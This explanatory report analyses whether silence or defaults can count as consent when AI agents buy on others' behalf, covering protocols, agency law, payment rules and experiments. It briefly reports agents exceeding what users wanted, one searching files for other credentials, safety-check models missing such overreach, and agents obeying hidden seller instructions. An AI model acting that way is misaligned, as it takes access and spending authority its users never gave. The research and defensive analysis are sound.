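But the draft is inconsistent about what the agent must have done. It first describes consent as proceeding "after discovering the terms", but later defends the rule by saying the terms "were discoverable". An agent whose developers have never heard of the protocol may not look for the file. Its principal is then like a shopper who never noticed a browsewrap, and would probably not be bound. The appendix is more hopeful for sellers, stating that courts have "generally upheld" implied acceptance of conspicuous terms.

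The first level is weaker on assent because the Ninth Circuit's JustAnswer ruling requires the seller to state which act counts as agreement, and the seller's file only has to contain a link. The rule that proceeding means consent is in the protocol's documentation, which the buyer may never have seen. A seller could repeat the rule in its terms, and the Fourth Circuit's reasoning in the CuriosityStream case would support that. To meet the Ninth Circuit's test, however, the seller should put the rule where the agent acts, for example by adding "Paying this invoice accepts the linked terms" to the payment request. The sentence would take almost no effort to add, and the agent could check it against its mandate before paying.

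Even with that sentence, the supplier in the running example could not use the first level to treat silence as acceptance, because an agent that downloads the new price and does nothing has not proceeded with a purchase. Under Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, a completed deal also stays under the recorded version of the terms, even if the seller later publishes another. Subscriptions are harder, because a supplier could argue that each monthly charge is a new transaction on the latest terms.

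The purchasing firm could also use the rule against the supplier, by publishing its own terms and treating shipment as consent to them. Each side would then have proceeded after finding the other's terms, and a court would face the same conflict as in the sensor order.

### Hashes, signatures and disputes

The second level prevents disputes about which version of the terms applied. The seller publishes a hash of the terms, a short string computed from the text that changes if even one letter is altered, and repeats it in its proposal. The agent computes the hash of the terms it has downloaded and stops if it doesn't match the seller's. If the hashes match, the agent pays, receives a receipt with the same hash and keeps a copy of the terms.

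Four Pillars explains that the check comes before payment so that the seller cannot change the terms after the agent has read them. Agents may keep their copy of the seller's file for up to 24 hours, so at the first level an agent could follow an outdated link without noticing. The hash proves only what the terms were, and according to the appendix, the buyer's consent is still implied at the second level.

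At the third level, the seller's file states that the seller requires explicit acceptance. The agent, or a person behind it, must sign the hash with a digital key, and if no signature arrives, there is no deal. Signing is a clear act of assent, like ticking the box in a clickwrap. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* makes signing optional and expects most small purchases to stay at the lower levels.

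*Level 3* goes too far in claiming that the signer cannot repudiate such a signature. The signature proves that someone used the key, not that the principal authorised them to. The draft's security section itself warns that someone who steals an agent's key could make any commitment in the principal's name.

Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* adds links to services such as arbitration and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers. In the draft's worked example, *Appendix A*, the seller chooses the AAA's arbitration rules. The AAA charges fees for administering arbitrations, so it stands to gain if agents routinely accept such clauses. A buyer should decide whether it wants arbitration before its agent starts signing.

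### What a buyer's policy can stop

The levels cover what sellers publish, while Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* describes how a principal can limit what its agent accepts. The policy is a mandate that software can apply. It might set a maximum price and contract length, list the acceptable legal systems and arbitration bodies, and refuse sellers that offer only the first level. It can also require a person's approval above a certain amount. In the worked example, an agent with a signing limit of $10,000 receives a proposal for an annual commitment of $25,000, and it signs only after a person reviews and approves the terms. If the person never answers, the signing process stays halted.

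PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) presents this halt as a feature of the protocol. In the preview draft, though, the buyer-policy section is only advisory, and the buyer must set up the software that applies it. The AAA's announcement describes the protocol as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal. A firm that adopts the protocol without a policy therefore gets better records, but nothing stops its agent from accepting bad terms.

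Even a well-designed policy can miss important clauses. A seller could hide instructions in its terms to manipulate the agent's AI model, so the draft advises that the policy software should check separate fields, such as the amount, governing law and dispute resolution method, rather than base its decisions on the wording of the terms. This is a sensible defence against manipulation, but the standard fields don't cover a cap on damages or a clause that treats silence as acceptance of a price rise. The policy could approve a $20 sensor under terms containing a damages cap that later costs the manufacturer $70,000, or a default-accept rule for future renewals. Adding a field that states what silence will mean would let buyers automatically refuse terms that treat it as acceptance.

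### A record for every clause

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a more demanding system, named after the Sanskrit word for consent. Kadaboina had earlier built a system for a consumer technology company that recorded which version of the terms each user accepted. Users spent a median of less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records didn't show that they understood what they had accepted. An agent can read every clause, and *Anumati* requires it to leave evidence that it has done so.

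The system uses three kinds of record:

1. The provider of a service publishes a policy document, which splits its terms into separate permissions, prohibitions and obligations. Each has an identifier that stays the same until its meaning changes.
2. Before using the service, the agent submits a consent record with an entry for every clause, stating whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The agent can accept the policy, reject it or accept it conditionally. If it disputes a clause, the provider must block the functions that the clause governs but can allow the rest.
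3. Before each action, the agent records which clause it checked, what it decided and why.

Kadaboina tested the idea with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One provided data analysis under a policy that prohibited behavioural profiling. The other accepted the policy and then tried to use the service for profiling. The software blocked that attempt and recorded the clause behind the decision, but allowed a later request for statistical analysis. The test shows that the parts work together on a simple policy, but it doesn't show how well agents would interpret a real contract.

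When the provider publishes new terms, the old consent record becomes stale, and the agent can't use the service until it submits a new one. If the supplier in the running example published its higher price as new terms, 48 hours of silence would stop new orders rather than count as acceptance of the price. The firm might then run out of parts. Kadaboina leaves open whether agents should get a grace period to finish work already under way.

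A consent record can also become stale when the agent changes, for example because the firm replaces its AI model. The provider then knows that the agent's past behaviour may no longer predict what it will do. But the provider has to rely on the agent's own report of its configuration, and even a trivial change to the agent's instructions would require fresh consent.

Kadaboina used a program to check the rules against every possible sequence of events within set limits, such as three policy updates and two changes to the agent. The agent never used a service without a valid consent record in any of these sequences. Kadaboina also found that a stale record always leads to a new one eventually, though the new one may be a refusal. This second result assumes that an agent able to take a step will eventually take it. An agent that has crashed permanently will not, so the result doesn't cover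 the failures that most often make silence hard to interpret.

The largest weakness is self-attestation. An agent can record that it understood a clause when it did not, or when its operator plans to break it. Kadaboina argues that a false record at least makes bad faith easier to prove. That is a good answer for dishonest operators, but a firm whose agent misread a clause in good faith would gain nothing from the agent's reading, and the record would make it harder for the firm to argue that the clause was a surprise. Kadaboina also assumes that UETA section 14 binds people to whatever contracts their agents form, although the section provides only that a contract may be formed.

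The records have other weaknesses as evidence. The provider's copy is authoritative, although agents should keep their own. Signatures are optional, and the published checking software does not yet verify them. An AI model may interpret the same policy differently on two occasions, so Kadaboina recommends a more predictable program for real use. At least at first, the system is best suited to organisations that already trust each other.

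### Starting from the buyer's side

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, starts from the buyer's authorisation instead of the seller's terms. The buyer signs digital documents called mandates. In the first version, a cart mandate covered a specific purchase, while an intent mandate set conditions in advance, including for purchases made while the buyer was away. A payment mandate showed banks and card networks that an agent was involved. If the buyer doesn't sign, the agent has no mandate to show the seller, so the buyer's silence does not count as authorisation.

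A mandate does not show that the buyer agreed to every term. As PYMNTS points out, a person who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget, not each choice within it. The mandate might prove that a $2,800 booking was within the limit, but not that the person accepted a no-refund clause. Four Pillars suggests using the AP2 mandate to record what the buyer authorised and the Legal Context Protocol to record the seller's terms. A court would still have to decide whether the authority to spend included authority to accept those terms. But a signed and dated mandate would be useful evidence that a firm had intended its agent's silence to count as accepting a small price rise.

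A privacy standard from the engineering association IEEE, nicknamed MyTerms, reverses the usual order of offer and acceptance. A person, usually through their own software, offers a website terms for the use of their data, chosen from a neutral organisation's list of standard agreements. The site can agree or refuse, with both sides keeping a record, and a site that never replies has not agreed.

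MyTerms puts the burden of replying on the company that wants the data. Its weakness is that a site can ignore the offer or turn the visitor away. MyTerms covers privacy, not prices, but firms could use a similar process for renewals. The purchasing firm would send the supplier its conditions in advance, and a 48-hour renewal notice would have no effect unless it met those conditions.

The table below compares how the protocols treat a missing reply and a decision to go ahead.

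| Protocol | Effect of no reply | Effect of proceeding | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA Contract Net | The silent agent drops out of the bidding | Accepting a bid commits the bidder to the job | Any messages the agents save |
| A2A | The task may wait indefinitely | Finishing a task does not show assent to an offer | Task states and any saved messages |
| MCP input request | The original call has ended, and nothing is approved | "Accept" submits the form, including any defaults left in place | The answer sent with the repeated call, if saved |
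| Optimistic blockchain schemes | The proposal stands when the window closes | The proposer risks a bond | Public record of the proposal and any challenge |
| Legal Context Protocol, level 1 | No consent | Counts as consent under the protocol, but courts may disagree | Any copies the parties save |
| Legal Context Protocol, level 2 | No consent | Consent is still implied | Terms, hash and receipt |
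| Legal Context Protocol, levels 3 and 4 | No deal without a signature, where the seller requires one | The buyer signs before the deal goes ahead | Signed acceptance, plus dispute details at level 4 |
| Anumati | Without a current consent record, the agent cannot use the service | Requires a consent record and a check before each action | Entries for each clause and reasons for each action |
| AP2 | No signed mandate, so no proof of authority | The agent may buy within the mandate | Signed mandates |
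| MyTerms | The site has not agreed to the person's terms | The site must first agree | Matching records on both sides |

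## May an agent go ahead when its own user does not answer?

An agent may go ahead without an answer if its user has already authorised the purchase. If it still needs permission, the user's silence does not normally count as permission. So if the purchasing agent asks about the supplier's higher price while the manager is on holiday, the question is whether the agent already has authority to bind the firm. Agency law has rules for this, but courts have not settled how far those rules apply to software.

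### Three ways to handle an unanswered question

A firm can authorize its agent in advance to act within limits, for example by giving it a standing instruction to accept small price rises. When the agent acts within those limits, the manager's silence means nothing, because nobody has asked the manager anything.

Developers can also make a request lapse if nobody answers it. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, works this way. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues the token that pays the seller only after this approval. Similarly, when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs without a screen on which to ask for help, the software ends the process if a safety check keeps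 blocking the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

In the third design, the agent proceeds after a timeout. It writes to the manager, "I will accept at 5 p.m. unless you tell me not to." This is the only design that treats silence as consent. The agent has no authority to accept before 5 p.m., and it then acts as though it does only because the manager has not replied.

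Whether the agent may go ahead depends partly on who chose the timeout. A manager who tells the agent "ask me first, but accept if I don't answer within an hour" has given it conditional authority in advance. Gibson reasoned similarly in the tax case that silence may bind people who have themselves committed to speaking up. But if a developer set the timeout and the manager never saw the setting, the manager has not agreed to anything.

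The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require providers of shopping agents to let consumers choose when the agent asks for approval. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) lists three settings: the agent asks before every contract, asks before those that meet the consumer's criteria, or never asks. None of them lets an agent treat an unanswered request as approval.

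### What a budget leaves open

Authority given in advance covers only what the user thought to mention. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits. The connection is only an hour, and the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags in that time. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition.

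A budget likewise does not show that the user accepts every term of a purchase within it, such as automatic renewal. Goodwin, a law firm, says providers can either treat a purchase as authorised when it meets the most important conditions, or make users review the seller's terms every time, which is safer but makes the product less attractive.

When the user sets the budget, a provider could instead ask about the few terms that could cost the user a lot, such as a flight's refund rules and the shortest acceptable connection. Without such instructions, the parties may honestly disagree about whether a purchase was authorised. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* describes an agent that misunderstands a customer's preferences and buys a more expensive product. The customer may consider the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the seller see a valid purchase. Some retailers try to settle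 the question themselves, and PYMNTS reports that Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

### Authority from past silence

A principal can give an agent actual authority without stating it. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1967), a company's chairman often committed it to contracts and told the board afterwards. The directors never appointed him to do this, but they went along with it for months. The English Court of Appeal held that their conduct had given him actual authority, so one of his later contracts bound the company.

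A manager could authorise a purchasing agent in the same way. Suppose the agent has accepted six small price rises without waiting for an answer and reported each one, and the manager has read the reports and let the firm pay. The agent could reasonably infer that it may accept a seventh. If the manager has instead clicked "approve" for each of the six, the inference is weaker, because those approvals also suggest that the manager expects to be asked.

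Software can also wrongly infer a user's consent. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic tested this check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of the new one.

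Apparent authority depends on what the principal has shown the counterparty. The supplier cannot see the agent's messages to the manager, so the manager's silence gives it no reason to believe that the agent has authority. But if the firm has paid after every renewal that its agent accepted, the supplier may reasonably believe that the agent can accept renewals. The firm could then be bound even if it had privately told the agent to wait for approval. The supplier would have a much weaker case if the agent had told it that a manager still needed to decide.

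### Does an unread log count as knowledge?

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The principal can do this by saying so, by keeping the benefits of the deal, or by failing to object when a reasonable person would have. But the principal must generally know the material facts. If the manager knows that the agent accepted a higher price but not that it also signed up for five years, the manager's silence does not ratify the contract.

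An activity log that nobody has opened makes the facts available to the manager but does not give the manager that knowledge. The supplier also cannot easily rely on the rule that a principal is treated as knowing what its agent knows. An agent always knows what it has done, so if its knowledge counted here, every unauthorised purchase would be ratified as soon as the principal failed to object.

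The manager cannot safely ignore every report, though. People who approve a deal knowing that they don't know the details bear the risk of whatever they didn't check. A court could likewise treat the manager as having approved the deal if a message headed "Five-year contract accepted, please review" sat unanswered on the manager's screen for a month. A single line among 3,000 routine log entries would be much weaker evidence of approval. A summary written by the agent would be weaker still if it left out the disputed term, because even a manager who read it would not have known about that term.

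The timing matters because a firm that has learned of an unauthorised contract could wait to see whether prices rise before deciding whether to ratify it. Treating a long, informed silence as approval prevents this. The firm must also accept or reject the contract as a whole, so it cannot keep the goods and reject the price.

### Deadlines for reporting a payment

Consumers can lose money by staying silent about payments they never approved. Regulation E, the American rule on debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, makes their share of the loss depend on when they tell the bank. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen card:

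- Customers who report the loss within two business days of discovering it owe at most $50.
- Customers who report it later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first unauthorised payment, owe at most $500.
- Customers who miss the 60-day deadline can also owe the full amount of any later payments, until they tell the bank.

In one of Benton's examples, a customer knows on 1 January that a debit card has been stolen. The thief spends $100 on 2 January and $600 on 6 January, the bank sends a statement on 30 January, and the thief spends another $400 on 10 April. The customer reports the theft on 11 April and owes $900: $50 of the first payment, $450 of the second and all $400 of the third.

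A bank customer who is late to report a theft has not ratified it. The bank can charge the customer more than the first $50 only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented the later payments, so the rule makes customers pay for harm they could have stopped. The bank must extend the deadlines for a customer who had a good reason for not reporting, such as a hospital stay or a long trip. It cannot increase the customer's share of the loss because of carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card.

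These protections cover payments by a thief more clearly than payments by the user's own agent. *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, an older numbering of the regulation, defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority". The definition excludes payments by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. A customer who lends a relative a debit card to spend $50 is therefore responsible if the relative spends $500. Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents and considers liability between user and bank largely settled.

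Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes for sellers, is less certain, because regulators have not said whether an AI agent counts as a person who received the card. But even if the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant, the user may not be protected, because the user would then have started the payment, and the regulation protects consumers only from payments that someone else starts.

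The user has a better argument if they never gave the agent the card. Anthropic describes a coding agent that hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials. If a shopping agent found a saved card this way, it would be harder to say that the user had given it the card, and the reporting deadlines might then apply. Otherwise, the user loses money by staying silent instead of withdrawing permission, so a user who loses trust in an agent should tell the bank as well as switch the agent off.

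Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. According to Chargeflow, Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for the actions of an agent payment provider. Customers can still dispute charges for goods that did not arrive as agreed, and the seller then usually bears the loss.

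Firms have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a payment order generally binds a business if its bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment. If the purchasing agent pays the supplier's higher price through the firm's usual system, the firm will probably have to recover the money from the supplier or the agent's provider.

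### How people respond when agents ask

Letting unanswered requests lapse protects users only if they consider requests before approving them. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from Claude Code, which long asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

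Many experienced users stop answering individual requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an Anthropic study in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything itself about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this as a gradual build-up of trust, but cautions that some users may simply be setting up the product the way they like it. Not all of them have stopped paying attention, since experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

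Most permission requests are probably harmless, so high approval rates do not prove that people are careless. In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. People may take more care when their own files or money are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. Still, so few testers refused that it would be unwise to rely on a permission request as the only safeguard.

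The experiment partly supports the common explanation that too many questions lead people to approve without thinking. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even early on, though, they missed about 83% of the dangers, so asking less often would help but would not solve most of the problem.

What the agent asks about may matter more. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that people engage with questions about what they want, which supports agreeing on limits in advance, when the user can consider the whole task, instead of asking about each step. The higher rejection rate does not show that users are better at noticing danger in a plan, since some may just be refining their ideas.

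Limits set in advance protect users only if they are narrow, but many users set very broad ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command outright and another 43% whose rules had practically the same effect. A user who is tired of approving purchases might set a $10,000 limit and never look at it again. A shopping agent would be safer if it suggested a low limit for each purchase, an expiry date and separate permission for anything the user cannot return.

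### A fare that expires at night

Suppose a user asks an agent at 11 p.m. to find a flight to a conference in three days, with a budget of $700, and goes to bed. At 2 a.m. the agent finds a non-refundable seat for $400, available for another 20 minutes. A refundable seat at $550 will still be available in the morning. Buying the cheaper seat saves $150 if the user wants it, but wastes $400 if the user's plans change and the seat goes unused.

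Under the first design, the user told the agent at 11 p.m. that it could buy a non-refundable ticket for less than $450, so the agent buys the seat at once. Under the second, the agent asks, gets no answer and lets the offer expire. Under the third, it asks at 2:00, gets no answer and buys the seat at 2:15.

| Design | If the user wants the seat | If the user does not | Can the user undo the result? | Who bears the error? |
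|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in advance | Saves $150 | Loses $400 | Only if the airline allows it | The user, unless the agent exceeded its limits |
| Request lapses | Pays $150 more in the morning | Loses nothing | The offer is gone, but other seats remain | The user, who loses at most $150 |
| Proceeds after a timeout | Saves $150 | Loses $400 | Only if the airline allows it | The user at first, with a possible claim against the provider |

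By the threshold for unanswered offers, buying the seat is worthwhile only if the chance that the user wants it is above 400 / 550, or about 73%. Waiting from 2:00 to 2:15 does not help the agent estimate that chance, because a sleeping user is silent whether or not they want the seat. The delay protects the user only if they are awake.

The airline will probably keep the $400 in any case. It has received a valid payment for a named passenger, and if the user linked the agent to an airline account, the airline has good reason to think the agent is allowed to book. The user would have to claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A provider that set the timeout itself would be in a weak position, because its records would show that the agent asked for permission and never got it.

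The user should object promptly on waking. If the user reads the message at 7 a.m., says nothing for two days and complains only when the conference is cancelled, the provider can argue that the user ratified the purchase. This argument would fail if the message did not say that the ticket was non-refundable.

A timeout is easier to defend when the user can undo the purchase. US rules have long required airlines to offer a free 24-hour hold or cancellation on many bookings made at least a week before departure. If this flight were further away and the user had a 90% chance of seeing the message and cancelling an unwanted ticket in time, the expected loss from an unwanted purchase would fall from $400 to $40, and the threshold would fall to about 21%. The provider would still need the user's agreement to the timeout.

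ChatGPT Wallet would let this offer expire, because the user has to approve every purchase. According to Constantin, OpenAI expects users to eventually leave purchases entirely to the agent, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Some sellers may not accept such purchases. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets.

The agent could have avoided most of the difficulty by asking at 11 p.m. whether the user would accept a non-refundable fare, and up to what price. Before the holiday begins, the purchasing agent could likewise ask the manager about likely price rises.

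## How do AI agents behave when accepting is the default?

In most experiments so far, AI agents have kept a seller's pre-selected option at least as often as people do. People keep these options so often that keeping one is weak evidence of what either a person or an agent wants.

Some of the experiments measure inaction by counting how often an agent leaves a ticked box alone. Others count how often it acts, either by pressing a button to accept or by paying for the first offer it receives, so only the untouched box resembles the purchasing agent's silence.

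### Defaults and people

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When participants had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. Across European countries, effective consent rates ran from about 4% to 28% where people had to opt in, and from about 86% to almost 100% where they had to opt out.

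The group with no default shows how well each rule matched what people would choose if asked. The opt-out rule came close, but only because most participants were willing to donate. An equally strong default for a warranty that few people want would record consent from many who would have refused.

In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and estimated that a default shifts choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). They explain in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* that, when there are two options, this means people choose the pre-selected one 27 percent more on average. The effect varied a good deal between studies, and *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects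 than the early work.

Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults work. First, according to Johnson and Goldstein, changing a default takes physical and cognitive effort and is sometimes emotionally difficult. Second, people may take the pre-selected option as a recommendation. Third, the default sets a reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss.

AI agents tend to take the shortest route to finishing a task, and unticking a box is an extra step even for an agent that doesn't get tired. An agent can also read a pre-filled value as advice. It may treat a ticked box as a step that someone has already completed, though it presumably feels no loss when it unticks one.

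### Boxes that nobody unticks

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six AI agents on websites they had built, each containing one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they would not otherwise make. On one site, a box agreeing to share personal information was already ticked. Four of the six agents left it ticked. Two of those four had noticed it, and one explained that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". The other two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, stopped to ask the user.

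A purchasing agent could misread the supplier's notice in the same way. If the notice says that the contract will renew automatically, an agent whose task is to keep parts in stock may conclude that it has nothing left to do.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live shopping, food and travel websites. They gave 313 tasks to five agents, while 29 people each did between 10 and 20. One of the inserted patterns pre-selected a $99.99-a-year membership. People rejected pre-selected options 44.1% of the time. The best agent, which used GPT-5, rejected them 36.7% of the time, and the worst, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13.3%. None of the differences between people and agents on a particular pattern was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study doesn't establish that agents are worse. The instructions may also have affected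 the results. In one sample task, a pizza order, they were to keep all other options at their defaults, so an agent that left an extra in the order may have been following them literally.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found a much larger gap overall between agents and people. They tested six agents and 200 people on 600 generated tasks and 100 taken from real websites. On the generated tasks, dark patterns worked on agents between 59.6% and 78.5% of the time, compared with 31.0% for people. But most of that gap came from patterns that provoke or block an action. Fake signs of popularity, for example, worked on people 17.7% of the time and on agents 60% to 94.1% of the time. The category closest to inaction is "sneaking", which includes pre-selected add-ons and items the site adds to the cart. It worked on 54.5% of people, and slightly less often on the agent that used OpenAI's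 o3.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on four purpose-built websites. The shopping site added a warranty to the cart with every purchase, and the dark pattern succeeded if the agent checked out without removing the warranty. Sneaking patterns like this succeeded 33.9% of the time on average, but rates for individual agents ranged from 0% to 74.1%.

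| Study | What the buyer left in place | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | A ticked box for sharing information | 66.7% | Four of six left it, two asked the user |
| Guo and colleagues | Pre-selected options | 55.9% | 63.3% to 86.7% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Sneaked-in costs, items or add-ons | 54.5% | 50.0% to 86.2% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Sneaking, including an added warranty | Not tested | 0% to 74.1% |

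Developers have since replaced most of the models behind these agents, so the agents' percentages are out of date, but they still show how weak an untouched box can be as evidence of agreement. Suppose 10% of shoppers want a pre-selected membership and leave it in place, and the rest use an agent that fails to remove it 63.3% of the time, like the GPT-5 agent in *SusBench*. By the formula for unanswered offers, a seller who treats the untouched option as a yes will be right about 15% of the time. If the shoppers bought for themselves and failed 55.9% of the time, that figure would be about 17%. In both cases the seller has learned little beyond the 10% it started with. This supports the Ninth Circuit's refusal in the JustAnswer case to count a pre-ticked box as the customer's own tick, whether customers shop for themselves or use an agent.

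People and agents both did even worse when they had to look for information. In *SusBench*, some pages hid an extra fee behind a line of text that the shopper had to click. People opened it 17.6% of the time. Although an agent may be able to read a 40-page document in seconds, the agents opened it only 8.3% to 14.7% of the time.

### Do stronger models do better?

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to manipulate. They tested four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL. Dark patterns worked 38.5% of the time on the smallest, which has 3 billion parameters, and 73.7% of the time on the largest, which has 72 billion. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) instead of 256, the rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. For o3, more reasoning made no clear difference.

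The result for model size may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy an unwanted warranty. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings in which weaker agents avoided a dark pattern but failed the task. In most of them, the agent got stuck or gave up before the pattern could affect it. The two agents that fell for dark patterns most often were also among the best at finishing tasks.

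Incompetence is a less convincing explanation for Gemini, since the same model was tested with different amounts of reasoning. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. With little reasoning, Gemini closed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose another product. With much more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue that the air fryer was worth buying, and bought it.

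Newer evidence suggests that reasoning affects agents' responses to defaults and to sales talk differently. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to a simulated grocery store to choose one product from each of six categories. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the same companies. Some saw a plain store, some saw one with defaults, and some saw one with messages about what other people chose. Half of the conditions used no reasoning and half used a high level of it.

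Both defaults and social messages changed what the agents bought. More reasoning reduced the effect of defaults, mainly in the three larger models, and increased the effect of social messages, mainly in the smaller ones. These results fit the air fryer case. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that an option is pre-selected, but it also spends longer on what the seller has written. More reasoning therefore does not always make agents worse at handling pre-selected options.

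### The wording of a default

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, removed the web page altogether and gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, a text-only game. Four players share a resource, each takes between 0 and 30 tokens of it, and each token is worth less if the group takes too many. In some versions, the instructions already contained a choice, such as 26, which the model could change. The researchers measured the pull of a default value d as:

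pull = P(choosing d when it is pre-filled) − P(choosing d with no default)

If a model chooses 26 in 5% of cases without a default and in 65% when 26 is the default, the pull is 0.6. Averaged over the models, the pull was positive for all six values tested in this game, including 26, which the researchers picked because no sensible strategy leads to it.

The wording of the instructions affected how often models accepted the default more than the choice of model did. Models followed the default least when told to "select whatever number you prefer". The same model could follow a default closely under one phrasing and almost ignore it under another. This makes it harder to treat an agent's response as consent, because the seller usually writes the notice. A seller might get fewer objections by writing "no action is needed" than by writing "reply to decline", even if the agent's principal wants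 the same thing in both cases.

The game doesn't quite measure inaction, since a model that followed the default still had to type the number. The researchers also turned reasoning off, and the grocery experiment suggests that defaults have the most influence when it is off.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tests a situation less like silence, because the model must explicitly accept or decline the default. In its default game, a model chooses between baskets of prizes and can spend points to reveal what they contain. Before the model starts, the game offers it the basket with the most prizes, so accepting is often reasonable.

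### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which both customers and businesses use agents. The customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one. They chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most, chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

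A payment is much better evidence of acceptance than silence, but it is poor evidence that the agent compared the offers. Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, but the customer loses money if a cheaper one arrives a minute later. When agents take the first offer, businesses also have more reason to reply quickly than to lower their prices.

The order of search results mattered much less. When a search listed three identical businesses, the strongest models chose each position about equally often, while the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches. But when the search returned 100 results instead of three, worse purchases reduced the total benefit to restaurant customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

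Bansal and colleagues also let businesses describe themselves dishonestly, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models did not, and they often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used hidden instructions. Stronger models were better at resisting manipulation in this market, but no better at waiting for a second offer.

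### Which defences helped?

Warning the agent helps a little. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agents' instructions, which made the patterns 12% less effective on average. A second AI model that inspected each page and pointed out the suspicious element made them 28.6% less effective on average. Both defences worked best against false urgency and fake popularity, which are easy to see, and less well against patterns that take several steps to escape.

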